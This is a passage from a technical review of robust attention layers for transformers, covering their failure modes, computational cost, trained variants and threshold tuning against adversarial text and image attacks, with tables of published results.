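Moving the outlier in the original example from 14 to 104 raises the starting average to 14.9. The residuals are then 9.9, 9.7, 10.1 and 89.1. All of them exceed γ = 4, so every MCP factor is zero and step 3 would divide zero by zero. The PyTorch function in the published pseudocode avoids this by never dividing by less than 10⁻¹². The new weights and the output are then all zero, although no token has a value near zero.

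The next round starts from 0, where the residuals are 5.0, 5.2, 4.8 and 104. These also exceed 4, so the output stays at zero for any K. Huber-MCP fails in the same way, and in this example any outlier at 47 or beyond causes the failure. The result is consistent with the descent theorem because U is flat when every factor is zero, so every point satisfies the inequality. The MCP loss is 2 at both 14.9 and 0.

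In a transformer, an attention head that outputs all zeros adds nothing to the token's representation. The residual connection still carries the token's earlier vector past the layer, so the damage may be limited, but an attacker could use the fault to switch off a head. The fault is probably rare in BERT at γ = 4, where Hou and colleagues measured typical distances of only 2.5 to 2.8 between perturbed tokens and the correct output. A smaller γ or a model with larger value vectors would make it more likely.

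Using Huber's loss for the first round is a better repair than keeping the previous estimate whenever the factors vanish, which would return 14.9 and leave the full effect of the attack in place. The Huber round takes the estimate from 14.9 to 6.21, which is within 4 of every clean token, and one MCP round from there gives 5.03.

### When a distance is zero

The ℓ1 and MCP factors contain 1/r_j, which is infinite if the estimate coincides with a value vector. The rescaling then divides infinity by infinity and produces "not a number", an error value that spreads through the rest of the network. In the example, an outlier at 46 would cause this. The estimate would start at 9.1 with only the token at 5.2 within range, so the first round would move it exactly onto that token and the second round would divide by zero.

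A residual can also be zero for a more ordinary reason. In models that generate text, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token has an attention weight of 1 on itself. Its output is its own value vector, and its residual is zero. The published pseudocode for MCP does not guard against this. Hou and colleagues obtained results with ℓ1 and MCP on LLaMA, so either their working code has a guard or rounding errors kept the computed distances above zero. Their graph-network version leaves each node's distance to itself out of the sum, but attention cannot do the same because the first token would have nothing left to average.

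*Kernel based regression with robust loss function via iteratively reweighted least squares* (2019) defines the factor at zero separately and lists a bounded factor among the conditions for IRLS to converge. Huber and Huber-MCP meet this condition because their factor is 1 near zero, but the factors of ℓ1 and MCP grow without limit as the distance r approaches zero. The usual remedy, which *Global Convergence of Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Subspace Recovery* also uses, is to replace each r with max(r, ε), where ε is small.

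This floor changes the loss. For ℓ1, the factor becomes

1/max(r, ε) = (1/ε) × min(1, ε/r)

which is Huber's factor with δ = ε, multiplied by a constant that cancels in the rescaling. The same algebra turns MCP with a floor into Huber-MCP with δ = ε.

A very small floor prevents the error but can leave the estimate almost stuck on a token. With the outlier at 46, three MCP rounds give 5.17 if ε = 0.01 and 5.05 if ε = 0.1, while the exact answer is 5.00. Heng and colleagues face a similar trade-off when smoothing the absolute value in regression. They start with heavy smoothing and gradually reduce it to a fixed lower limit.

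Of the four robust losses, only Huber's avoids both faults without a repair, because its factor is never infinite and never zero.

### Operations and running time

With N tokens and D numbers per vector, ordinary attention takes about 2N²D multiplications, half for the scores and half for the average. Each IRLS round adds another 2N²D, half for the distances and half for the new average. Hou and colleagues give the total for K rounds as (1 + 2K)N²D, which is 7N²D at K = 3. This omits the ordinary average that their algorithm computes first, so the full count is (2 + 2K)N²D, which at K = 3 is four times as many multiplications as ordinary attention. For the robust kernel density attention of Han and colleagues, Hou and colleagues count (2 + 3K)N²D + 2KN³, and the last term dominates for long inputs.

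Hou and colleagues also timed BERT with MCP layers on news articles.

| Model | Average time (ms) | Relative to BERT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.14 | 1.0 |
| K = 1 | 9.04 | 1.5 |
| K = 2 | 11.67 | 1.9 |
| K = 3 | 14.34 | 2.3 |
| K = 4 | 17.33 | 2.8 |
| K = 5 | 19.89 | 3.2 |
| K = 6 | 21.87 | 3.6 |

Each round takes about 2.6 ms. The multiplications account for only a small part of this, because most of BERT's arithmetic is in the learned matrices, outside the attention step. Even at BERT's maximum length of 512 tokens, three rounds would add about 30% to the whole model's multiplications, yet the measured time rose by 134%. The rest probably comes from moving N × N tables in and out of memory for each distance, factor and rescaling step. Faster code could reduce that overhead, so the timings reflect this implementation more than the method.

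### Memory and fused kernels

Each N × N table has one entry for every pair of tokens in every head. For LLaMA-7B, with 32 heads and 2,048 tokens in 16-bit numbers, one table for one layer takes about 268 MB. The robust layer needs two of these tables at the same time, one for the attention weights and one for the distances. At 32,768 tokens, a single table would take about 69 GB.

Ordinary attention can avoid storing the full table of attention weights by using fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which process the tokens in small blocks. ProAttention's pseudocode takes the full table as input, so it cannot simply run after such a kernel. It also needs more than a single pass, because the distances in each round depend on the completed estimate from the previous round.

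In principle, the kernel could make a separate pass for each round. For each block, it would recompute the scores, measure the distances to the current estimate, and add to running totals of a_j w_j v_j and a_j w_j. Recomputing the scores would raise the operation count at K = 3 from 8N²D to 11N²D, but the kernel would never have to store an N × N table.

Racioppo avoids the extra passes by basing the robust factors on the match between query and key, which the layer computes before it averages any values. The drawback is that the factors ignore the values themselves. The method amounts to a single IRLS step. It runs on standard fused attention when the factors fall exponentially with distance, and needs only a small change to each score inside one kernel when they fall more slowly.

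Storage matters less when a model generates text one token at a time, because there is only one query and each table shrinks to a single row. The layer still reads the stored value vectors once for the ordinary average and once more in each round. With K = 3 rounds, it reads the values four times and the keys once, while ordinary attention reads each once.

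## Training models with robust attention

An engineer can train a model with the robust estimator already in place instead of adding it to a finished model. The rest of the network then learns from the robust layer's outputs, whereas the later layers of a finished model were trained on ordinary averages. This approach requires a full training run. It changes only the layer and leaves the training data as they are, unlike adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs. Hou and colleagues combined adversarial training with ProAttention.

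Han and colleagues trained small language and image models this way in 2022. Unlike ProAttention's estimators, theirs apply to the keys as well as the values, so they can also reduce the weight of a token whose key is unusual.

### Attention as kernel regression

Han and colleagues treat each key and its value as one observation of an unknown function f, with v_j = f(k_j) + noise. The layer's output for a query q is then an estimate of f(q). The Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a regression method from the 1960s, averages the observed values and gives the most weight to observations near q:

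f̂(q) = Σ_j K(q − k_j) v_j / Σ_j K(q − k_j)

Here K is a kernel, a bump-shaped function such as the Gaussian K(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/2σ²), whose width is σ.

The Nadaraya-Watson formula comes from two density estimates. The expected value of v at a given k is ∫ v p(v, k) dv / p(k), where p(v, k) is the joint density of values and keys and p(k) is the density of keys alone. A kernel density estimate places one bump on each data point and averages the bumps. Replacing both densities with such estimates and integrating over v turns each bump in the numerator into v_j times a bump in k, which gives the formula.

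Expanding the squared distance shows how this relates to softmax:

K(q − k_j) = exp(−‖q‖²/2σ²) × exp(−‖k_j‖²/2σ²) × exp(q·k_j/σ²)

The query's factor is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio, but the key's factor cancels only if all the keys have the same length. In that case σ² = √D gives exactly the softmax weights. Otherwise the two formulas can give very different weights. If σ = 1, the query has length 1, and two keys of lengths 1 and 3 point in the same direction as the query, softmax gives the longer key 88% of the weight because its dot product with the query is larger. The Gaussian kernel gives 88% to the shorter key because it coincides with the query. Han and colleagues call the assumption of normalised keys mild, saying that transformers normalise them in practice, but BERT and LLaMA use keys of varying length.

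The Nadaraya-Watson estimate is also a weighted least-squares estimate, with the kernel values as weights. ProAttention replaces the squared distance in the least-squares problem with a robust loss. Han and colleagues instead make the two density estimates robust.

### Reweighting in kernel space

A kernel density estimate is an average of functions. In a suitable space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the average p is the function with the smallest sum of squared distances to the bumps. Robust kernel density estimation (RKDE) changes the loss:

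minimise Σ_j ρ(‖K(· − x_j) − p‖)

This is an M-estimator of a density rather than of the layer's output. The solution is a weighted sum of bumps whose weights are proportional to ρ′(r_j)/r_j, where r_j is now the distance between a bump and the density estimate. IRLS finds the weights as before, and the trained models run one round of it in each layer. Han and colleagues try Huber's loss and Hampel's loss. The influence under Hampel's loss rises to a threshold, stays constant and then falls to zero.

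The layer computes one set of weights, ω_j^joint, from keys and values joined together, and another, ω_j^key, from the keys alone. Its output is

Σ_j ω_j^joint K(q − k_j) v_j / Σ_j ω_j^key K(q − k_j)

In this formula, the ω weights measure how typical a token is of the whole sequence and do not depend on the query, whereas ProAttention compares each token with the output for a particular query. The combined weights also need not sum to 1. If a query attends to a single token with an ordinary key and an unusual value, this layer outputs a scaled-down copy of the value vector, while ProAttention returns it in full.

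The distance r_j behaves differently from a residual between value vectors. Han and colleagues illustrate an outlier as a point whose bump is much longer, as a vector in the function space, than the others. With a Gaussian kernel that cannot happen, because every bump has the same length. The distance is instead

r_j² = K(0) − 2p(x_j) + ‖p‖²

so a point stands out only if few others lie near it. With K(0) = 1, r_j can never exceed √2, and Huber's factor δ/r_j can never fall below δ/√2. A corrupted token therefore always keeps some weight, and its value vector still enters the numerator at full size.

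Suppose four tokens have identical keys, and therefore equal attention weights, and their values are 5.0, 5.2, 4.8 and 14. Ordinary attention gives 7.25. One round of Huber reweighting with σ = 1 and δ = 0.4 reduces the outlier's weight from 0.25 to 0.11 and the output to 6.01. If the outlier is 104 instead, its weight is still 0.11 and the output rises to 16.1. Huber's loss applied directly to the values, with δ = 1, gives 5.33 in both cases. The breakdown point of Huber RKDE attention is therefore no better than that of ordinary attention, although value vectors in a trained network are unlikely to be so extreme.

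### Scaled projection and median-of-means

The scaled and projected version (SPKDE) multiplies the ordinary density estimate by a number β above 1. It then finds the closest weighted density whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The scaling adds mass that the projection has to remove, and isolated points lose a larger share of theirs. With three almost identical tokens and one distant token, the distant one gets a weight of (2 − β)/4. This weight is 15% at β = 1.4, the setting in the main experiments, and zero at β = 2. SPKDE keeps the squared distance, so it is not an M-estimator with a robust loss. Its solution is unique, which avoids local minima, but every layer has to solve a quadratic program.

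Median-of-means attention selects a block of tokens without using a loss function. The layer draws several random blocks, computes the density of the keys at the query within each one, and picks the block with the median density. It then applies ordinary attention to that block alone. The choice depends only on the keys, so the layer does not detect a token with a normal key and a corrupted value.

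Han and colleagues prove a guarantee for a related version built on Fourier kernels. The guarantee requires more than twice as many blocks as outliers, so that outliers can spoil only a minority of the blocks. With 256 tokens and ten outliers, this means at least 21 separate blocks of about twelve tokens each. Such small blocks contain too little of the text, so the language models use overlapping blocks, each 80% as long as the sequence. Each outlier then lands in more than half of the blocks, and the proof no longer applies. If the method works in this form, it may be because a model trained on sequences with random gaps learns not to depend on any single word.

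### Results with swapped words

Han and colleagues trained language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then replaced keywords in the test text with the token "AAA". They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

| Model | Small, clean | Small, swapped | Medium, clean | Medium, swapped |
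|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 34.29 | 74.56 | 29.60 | 68.12 |
| RKDE, Huber | 32.29 | 55.68 | 27.89 | 51.22 |
| RKDE, Hampel | 32.35 | 57.92 | 27.44 | 51.03 |
| SPKDE | 32.18 | 54.97 | 27.35 | 49.14 |
| Median-of-means | 34.68 | 52.14 | 29.98 | 47.92 |

In the small model, the swaps multiply perplexity by 2.2 with plain attention, by 1.7 with Huber's loss and by 1.5 with median-of-means. Median-of-means performs slightly worse on clean text because each query attends to only part of the context. Combining it with FourierFormer, an attention variant with a different kernel, lowered the medium model's perplexity on swapped text to 44.97.

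These improvements are large, but the attack is a mild test of a defence because it always uses the same meaningless replacement token, which is easy to recognise as foreign. TextFooler and similar attacks instead substitute synonyms that fit the sentence.

The reweighting models also outperform the plain one on clean text, although a robust estimator would not normally do better on well-behaved data. Training loss fell too, and Han and colleagues suggest as an explanation that the training data themselves contain noise or outliers.

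### Results on images

The image models are versions of ViT-tiny, with 5.7 million parameters, trained on ImageNet. The attacks had access to the defended model and a perturbation budget of 1/255, compared with 8/255 in many image studies. PGD took 20 steps. SPSA, the third attack, estimates the gradient from the model's outputs on slightly altered images instead of computing it. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

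| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT | 72.23 | 52.61 | 41.84 | 48.34 |
| RVT | 74.37 | 53.67 | 43.39 | 51.43 |
| RKDE, Huber | 72.83 | 55.83 | 44.15 | 52.42 |
| RKDE, Hampel | 72.94 | 55.92 | 44.23 | 52.48 |
| SPKDE | 73.22 | 56.03 | 44.51 | 52.64 |
| Median-of-means | 71.94 | 55.76 | 43.78 | 49.38 |

The gains under PGD range from 1.9 to 2.7 points, much smaller than the differences on swapped text. This fits the outlier explanation, since a pixel attack alters every patch. RVT, a vision transformer that other researchers designed for robustness, comes within about a point of the best result under PGD and is more accurate on clean images, though it has 7.2 million parameters. Adding median-of-means to FourierFormer raised its accuracy under PGD only from 41.34% to 41.38%.

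Accuracy improved more on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that fool image classifiers, rising from 0.18% with plain attention to 6.98% with Huber's loss. But the plain baseline looks too weak, because *QUEST* reports 8.2% on ImageNet-A for a plain model with the same size and similar clean accuracy.

### Cost and stated limits

On the image task, one training iteration took 0.35 seconds with DeiT, an efficiently trained ViT with standard attention. It took 0.37 seconds with median-of-means, 0.43 with one round of RKDE and 1.45 with SPKDE. Han and colleagues left SPKDE out of their scaling measurements, which covered models with up to 86 million parameters, because it requires so much computation. None of the three methods adds parameters to the model.

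They also note that choosing a robust loss takes some knowledge of what the outliers look like, and that the iterations may not converge to the best solution. RKDE and SPKDE assume Huber's model of contaminated data, which may not suit discrete data such as words. They propose median-of-means to address these problems, but accept that it will probably do worse on clean data. Without any attack, it was less accurate than the plain transformer on three of five time-series tasks.

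### Changing the keys instead of the average

The RKDE layer uses both normalised keys and robust weights, so part of the image gain may come from the normalised keys. *QUEST* provides a comparison with normalised keys but no robust weights. Its spherical attention, with keys of length 1, is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, before any robust reweighting. It is an alternative design, not an M-estimator of the values.

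Long keys can do harm, as a small artificial task showed. Half of the training examples contained a shortcut to the answer. When models with standard attention failed to learn the real rule, the keys of the shortcut tokens had grown longer during training.

*Elliptical Attention* (2024) instead multiplies each coordinate of the query-key product by a factor that reflects how much that coordinate matters. The layer estimates these factors from differences between the value vectors of successive layers, which adds no learned parameters but gives noisy estimates. The output is still an ordinary weighted average, so this design is not an M-estimator either.

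*QUEST* tested both designs, and their combination, on ViT-tiny. AutoAttack, the last column, runs four strong attacks together.

| Attention | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.50 | 54.23 | 43.65 | 47.17 | 26.57 |
| Spherical | 73.33 | 56.90 | 45.26 | 50.70 | 27.29 |
| Elliptical | 71.53 | 55.96 | 46.30 | 57.96 | 27.35 |
| Elliptical and spherical | 72.48 | 56.39 | 47.25 | 59.15 | 28.54 |

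Normalising the keys adds 2.7 points under FGSM and 1.6 under PGD at the same budget of 1/255. Huber RKDE gained 3.2 and 2.3 points over its own baseline. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models were trained differently, but it suggests that key normalisation could explain most of the image gain. Normalising the keys did not help on text. In *QUEST*, replacing 5% of words with "AAA" raised the small model's perplexity to 60.9 with standard attention and 61.1 with normalised keys. The large improvements that Han and colleagues found on swapped text therefore probably come from their estimators.

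The measured gain also depends on the choice of attack. In the table, elliptical attention gains 10.8 points under SPSA and only 0.8 under AutoAttack. SPSA was probably too weak here to be a good test of robustness, since it did less damage than PGD to every model despite having a budget of 0.1, about 25 times that of PGD. Han and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results. Their gains of two or three points might also shrink under it, but they might persist, since normalised keys gained 2.8 points under AutoAttack on the larger ViT-small.

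Other rival designs change how the layer normalises its weights. Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (*Your Attention Matters*, 2025) trained models with five kinds of attention on foggy images. The kind whose weights sum to 1 over the queries as well as over the keys kept the largest share of its clean accuracy in most settings, but the researchers ran no adversarial attacks.

### Softmax as a robust estimate

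The polar state estimator of Racioppo is an M-estimator, but of a direction instead of a value vector. It models each token as a noisy reading of one direction that rotates steadily along the sequence. The query serves as the current estimate of that direction, and the layer measures how far each key disagrees with it:

d_j² = 2κ_j (1 − cos θ_j)

Here θ_j is the angle between the query and key j, after a correction for their positions, and κ_j is the confidence in that key. The Student-t weight is

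w_j = (1 + d_j²/(νD))^−(ν+1)

where ν controls how quickly the weight falls. As ν grows, this approaches Welsch's weight, exp(−d_j²/D). If all keys have the same confidence, the constant part of d_j² cancels and a softmax of the cosines remains. Attention with normalised queries and keys is thus one IRLS round of a redescending M-estimator that starts from the query.

The Student-t weight suppresses mismatched keys less than softmax does, which limits its value for defence. At d_j² = 5D, Welsch's weight is 0.007, while the Student-t weight with ν = 1 is 0.028, about four times as much. The work is purely theoretical and reports no adversarial results for the polar estimator.

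An earlier paper, *Robust Filter Attention* (Racioppo, 2025), trained six-layer language models with Student-t attention weights and let the confidence in a token depend on its distance from the query. After training on 512-token passages, perplexity at that length was 27.54, compared with 27.93 for standard attention with rotary position encoding. At 4,096 tokens, the perplexities were 37.19 and 202.36, respectively. Replacing the Student-t weight with an exponential one raised perplexity to 27.98 at the training length but lowered it to 33.51 at 4,096 tokens. These experiments test robustness to longer texts and do not include attacks either.

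### Memory layers with a Huber objective

*It's All Connected* (2025) introduces MIRAS, a framework for layers that replace attention with a memory: a small network that goes on learning while the model reads. For each new token, the layer adjusts the memory so that the token's key retrieves something closer to its value. One MIRAS model, Yaad, does this with a Huber-type objective. If the memory is a single matrix W and its error on the new token is e = Wk − v, the basic Huber update is

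W ← W − η e kᵀ, if ‖e‖ ≤ δ

W ← W − η δ (e/‖e‖) kᵀ, if ‖e‖ > δ

where η is the step size. A token with a wildly wrong value therefore changes the memory no more than one whose error is exactly δ. The layer also normalises the keys, so a large k cannot multiply the capped error as an extreme predictor does in regression. Yaad itself uses a two-layer network as its memory and lets old content fade.

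Yaad has the objective of an M-estimator, but its layer takes only one gradient step per token rather than solving for the minimum. It also estimates the memory's parameters, not an attention output, so its results do not carry over to ProAttention. The model computes the threshold δ from the input, so an attacker who controls the text has some control over δ. *It's All Connected* evaluates models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on language modelling, common-sense reasoning and long contexts, where Yaad did better than a standard transformer. The paper does not test the models against adversarial attacks.

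### When training is necessary

The choice between training and plug-in use depends partly on how far a layer departs from standard attention on clean inputs. RKDE, SPKDE and spherical attention all need normalised keys. Putting any of them into BERT or LLaMA would change the attention weights on every input even before the defence took effect, as in the example where softmax and the kernel gave more weight to opposite keys. ProAttention with Huber's loss and a large δ hardly changes the outputs, so it can be used without training.

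Han and colleagues argue that using robust attention only at inference is enough if the training data are clean. Their experiments also used it during training, so they do not test this claim.

Training can also undo the defence when the attention layer uses Huber's loss on the values with a fixed δ. The network can shrink its value vectors until every residual is below δ, then scale the layer's output back up with the matrix that follows. The robust layer then computes an ordinary average, and standard training does not discourage this. The ℓ1 loss avoids the problem because its factors keep the same proportions when all distances shrink together. With Huber or Huber-MCP, counting the tokens that still receive a factor below 1 after training shows whether the defence remains active.

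## Setting the thresholds and the number of iterations

A robust attention layer has up to three numbers to set: the Huber threshold δ, the concavity parameter γ and the number of rounds K. Hou and colleagues start from δ = 1, γ = 4 and K = 3, then tune δ or γ for each task. These defaults do not transfer well between models. A γ of 4 worked well for BERT, but a smaller relative of BERT did best with a γ of 0.3 or 0.4. The best δ on language models ranged from 0.1 for Vicuna to 4 for T5.

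The paper's appendices contain many sweeps, in which one parameter varies while the others stay fixed. The sweeps show what each parameter does, and also that several rows in the main results tables combine figures from different settings.

### A tuning procedure

1. Set aside two groups of examples that played no part in training, one for tuning and one for the final measurements.
2. Run a few hundred clean inputs through the unmodified model. In each layer, record the distances between the value vectors and the ordinary output, counting each token in proportion to its attention weight, and note the median.
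3. Choose the loss: MCP for models about the size of BERT or ViT, Huber or Huber-MCP for models with billions of parameters.
4. Decide how much clean accuracy the application can afford to lose.
5. With K = 3, sweep the threshold from about half the median distance to three times the median. At each value, measure clean accuracy and the robust accuracy under every attack of interest, running each attack afresh against the defended model.
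6. Take the two best thresholds and sweep K for both, until robust accuracy stops rising or clean accuracy reaches the limit.
7. Among the settings within the limit, pick the one with the highest robust accuracy under the most damaging attack. Measure everything again on the second group of examples with that one setting, including the running time.

The advice on the loss comes from Hou and colleagues, who also varied the threshold and K separately. The other steps are inferred from their sweeps and from standard machine learning practice, and the procedure as a whole is untested.

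### Thresholds and the scale of the residuals

A threshold is meaningful only relative to the distances inside the layer, so the procedure begins by measuring clean residuals. If every value vector in a model were ten times as long, δ and γ would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

Statisticians usually divide the residuals by an estimate of their spread so that they can use the same constant for every dataset. For Huber's loss the traditional constant is 1.345, and *On Robust Aggregation for Distributed Data* (2025) uses it to combine estimates from many separate datasets. On normally distributed numbers, the resulting estimate is about 5% less efficient than the average. The constant is too small for attention, where the residuals are vectors with many components. A head in BERT works with vectors of 64 numbers. If each number has random noise with standard deviation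 σ, the length of the noise vector is usually close to 8σ, so a threshold of 1.345σ would put practically every clean token in the linear part of the loss. Setting the threshold at a quantile of the measured distances avoids this problem.

There is also a theoretical reason to set δ from the data. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) studies training across many computers, some of which may send malicious updates. Its criterion requires the squared error of a combining rule to stay below a constant times the average squared spread of the honest updates. Huber's loss with a fixed δ cannot meet this criterion. If the honest updates are all identical, their spread is zero and the criterion allows no error, but a single outlier still shifts the Huber estimate a little. The paper proposes a related rule with a threshold set from the data.

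In an attention layer, it is safer to compute the thresholds from clean inputs in advance and freeze them, so that an attacker cannot shift them through the input.

Hou and colleagues use the same δ or γ in every layer. This probably matters little for BERT. On film reviews, a typical original token is between 2.0 and 2.6 from the correct output, depending on the layer (taking square roots of the distances they measured), so a γ of 4 is between 1.5 and 2 times the clean distance in every layer. In a model whose layers differ more, the same γ could remove most tokens in one layer and hardly any in another. Setting γ to a fixed multiple of each layer's median distance would prevent that and still leave only one number to tune.

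### Why δ hardly matters on BERT

The same measurements can be used to roughly predict the effect of each threshold. In the second layer of BERT, the typical distance is 2.52 for an original token and 2.68 for a perturbed one. In the eleventh layer, where the gap is widest, the distances are 2.04 and 2.58. The ratio of the perturbed token's factor to the original token's factor shows how strongly a loss discriminates between them, with a ratio of 1 meaning no discrimination.

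| Setting | Layer 2 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Huber, δ = 1 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Huber, δ = 2 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Huber, δ = 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MCP, γ = 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| MCP, γ = 4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| MCP, γ = 3 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| MCP, γ = 2 | both factors zero | both factors zero |

When δ is below both tokens' distances r, their Huber factors are δ/r, so δ cancels out of the ratio between them. When δ is above both distances, each factor is 1 and the layer computes an ordinary average. Lowering δ from 2 to 1 therefore does not help for a typical token, and raising it to 3 removes the defence. MCP subtracts 1/γ from both factors, which widens the relative gap between them.

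The sweep on AG News, where the model sorts news articles by topic, fits this prediction. Plain BERT has a clean accuracy of 94.2% and a robust accuracy of 19.7% under the TextFooler attack.

| Setting | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Huber, K = 3, δ = 0.6 | 94.2 | 23.9 |
| Huber, K = 3, δ = 0.9 | 94.2 | 24.2 |
| Huber, K = 3, δ = 2 | 94.1 | 22.5 |
| Huber, K = 3, δ = 3 | 94.2 | 21.7 |
| Huber, K = 3, δ = 5 | 94.1 | 20.0 |
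| MCP, K = 2, γ = 1 | 92.9 | 28.7 |
| MCP, K = 2, γ = 2 | 93.1 | 30.4 |
| MCP, K = 2, γ = 3 | 93.7 | 31.7 |
| MCP, K = 2, γ = 4 | 93.7 | 33.9 |
| MCP, K = 2, γ = 5 | 93.3 | 32.8 |
| MCP, K = 1, γ = 4 | 93.9 | 26.8 |
| MCP, K = 3, γ = 4 | 93.2 | 37.8 |
| MCP, K = 4, γ = 4 | 93.7 | 37.2 |
| MCP, K = 5, γ = 4 | 93.6 | 39.2 |

Huber's robust accuracy stays between 23% and 24.2% for every δ up to 1, then falls towards the plain model's figure. Hou and colleagues describe the performance as insensitive to δ within an appropriate range. That is true, but it is a weak argument for using Huber, since even the best δ gains only 4.5 points.

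The forecast is less successful for MCP, ranking γ = 3 above γ = 4 although the sweep peaks at 4. The ratio compares only two typical tokens, so it misses the clean tokens farther out that a smaller γ also removes.

Under MCP, K has more effect than γ. Increasing K from one round to five adds 12.4 points of robust accuracy, while results across the five values of γ differ by at most 5.2 points. Most of the gain comes by the third round. Under Huber, K makes little difference. Robust accuracy is 24.2% after both three and seven rounds, and 25.8% after eight.

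Small differences in these tables mean little. Hou and colleagues report no error bars for the text experiments, citing the amount of computation required. If they attacked 1,000 articles, a robust accuracy of 24% would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Reusing the same articles at each setting makes comparisons somewhat more precise than this standard error suggests, but the dip from 37.8% to 37.2% between K = 3 and K = 4 could easily be noise.

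### One setting for several attacks

The γ that gives the highest robust accuracy can depend on the attack, as the sweep on IMDB film reviews shows for BERT with MCP and K = 3. Clean accuracy stayed between 93.3% and 93.9%.

| γ | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9 | 19.9 | 43.7 | 40.3 |
| 3 | 15.1 | 24.0 | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 26.6 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
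| 5 | 16.3 | 29.8 | 53.9 | 46.6 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 23.0 | 48.1 | 41.5 |

The best value of γ is 5 against TextBugger, 3 against PWWS and 4 against the other two attacks. A deployed model has to use one value without knowing which attack it will face. The natural choice is γ = 4, which has the highest average accuracy and the highest accuracy under TextFooler, the most damaging of the four. Compared with the best value for each attack, it lowers accuracy by 3.2 points under TextBugger and 0.4 under PWWS.

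Extra iterations helped more on IMDB than on AG News. Between K = 1 and K = 5, robust accuracy on IMDB rose from 12.4% to 22.1% under TextFooler and from 13.8% to 44.6% under TextBugger, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. Three of the four figures were still rising at K = 5, where the sweep ends, so the best K for this task may be higher, though each iteration adds running time.

### When a larger γ costs clean accuracy

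DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 66 million parameters, is much more sensitive to γ. Hou and colleagues tested it on RTE, where the task is to predict whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked it with TextFooler, requiring each substituted word to have a similarity of at least 0.7 to the original.

| Setting | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DistilBERT | 62.5 | 7.9 |
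| MCP, γ = 0.2 | 63.3 | 9.4 |
| MCP, γ = 0.3 | 62.4 | 20.6 |
| MCP, γ = 0.4 | 56.0 | 28.2 |
| MCP, γ = 0.5 | 55.6 | 20.2 |
| MCP, γ = 0.6 | 53.1 | 16.3 |

Tuning for robust accuracy alone leads to γ = 0.4, where robust accuracy peaks even under looser or stricter similarity rules. But RTE has only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of them right, and at γ = 0.4 the model loses half of its clean-accuracy margin over guessing. At γ = 0.3 it gains 12.7 points of robust accuracy and loses only 0.1 points of clean accuracy. Setting a limit on the loss of clean accuracy before the sweep would therefore lead to γ = 0.3.

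Peaks in the middle of the range also occur in quite different defences. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) cleans attacked images with a generative model and uses a threshold to decide how much of the image to treat heavily. Robust accuracy is best at a threshold of about 0.8, because a lower one damages the content of the image and a higher one leaves the perturbation in place. Clean accuracy rises steadily with the threshold, as expected when less of the image changes.

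On DistilBERT, by contrast, clean accuracy falls as γ grows, which is hard to explain from the formulas. If distances in DistilBERT resemble those in BERT, a γ of 0.2 would leave nearly every token out of range, and the published pseudocode would then return zeros. A model with most of its attention switched off should not match the plain model. DistilBERT's value vectors may lie much closer together, or the working code may keep the ordinary average when all the factors are zero. In the second case, a smaller γ would leave more outputs unchanged, which would explain both the high clean accuracy and the weak defence at 0.2. On AG News, however, BERT's clean accuracy was lowest at the smallest γ. The paper does not discuss this, so an engineer should not assume that a small γ is the aggressive setting or a large one the cautious setting. Counting how often all the factors are zero would settle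 this for any particular model.

### Graph attention

Hou and colleagues also put MCP into a graph attention network (GAT), in which each node averages over its neighbours, and tested it on the citation network Cora-ML. They varied γ from 1 to 7, with either one round or three. The columns give accuracy at each attack budget, expressed as a share of the links.

| Setting | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
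|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, γ = 1 | 84.14 | 78.51 | 75.70 | 72.06 | 66.34 |
| K = 1, γ = 7 | 84.26 | 77.77 | 74.21 | 68.94 | 62.31 |
| K = 3, γ = 1 | 82.75 | 77.59 | 75.04 | 71.47 | 66.53 |
| K = 3, γ = 7 | 84.57 | 78.47 | 75.15 | 70.47 | 63.94 |

They suggest that a large γ does well at small budgets because it stays closer to the original attention, while a small γ does better at large budgets because it limits the bias from outliers. The advantage of a small γ at large budgets appears at both values of K, with a lead of 2.6 to 4 points at a budget of 40%. The advantage of a large γ at small budgets appears only at K = 3. At K = 1, γ = 1 is ahead under any attack, and the difference on the clean graph is 0.12 points, well within the standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.54. As γ rises from 1 to 6, accuracy under attack falls almost steadily at K = 1 but rises and falls at K = 3. In any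 case, a large γ brings the layer closer to ℓ1 weighting, not to the original attention.

More rounds bring no clear benefit for this network. One round with γ = 1 equals or beats three rounds with γ = 1 at every budget in the table except 40%, where three rounds are better by 0.2 points. The best K evidently depends on the model as much as the best γ does.

### The price of robustness on images

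Robust estimators are less efficient than the ordinary average on clean data, even in textbook problems. For samples of 20 normally distributed numbers, *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) cites efficiency losses of 4.8% for Hampel's estimator, 11.2% for Tukey's and 17.0% for Huber's. In an already trained transformer, the mismatch with the later layers causes a further loss.

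ViT on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, shows the trade-off most clearly. The attack is PGD with seven steps, and the robust figures below may be too high if that attack was too weak. Every row except the second is for a single setting.

| Setting | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT | 98.74 | 34.61 | 1.83 | 0.26 |
| Pro-ViT in the paper's main table | 98.40 | 77.39 | 48.11 | 33.40 |
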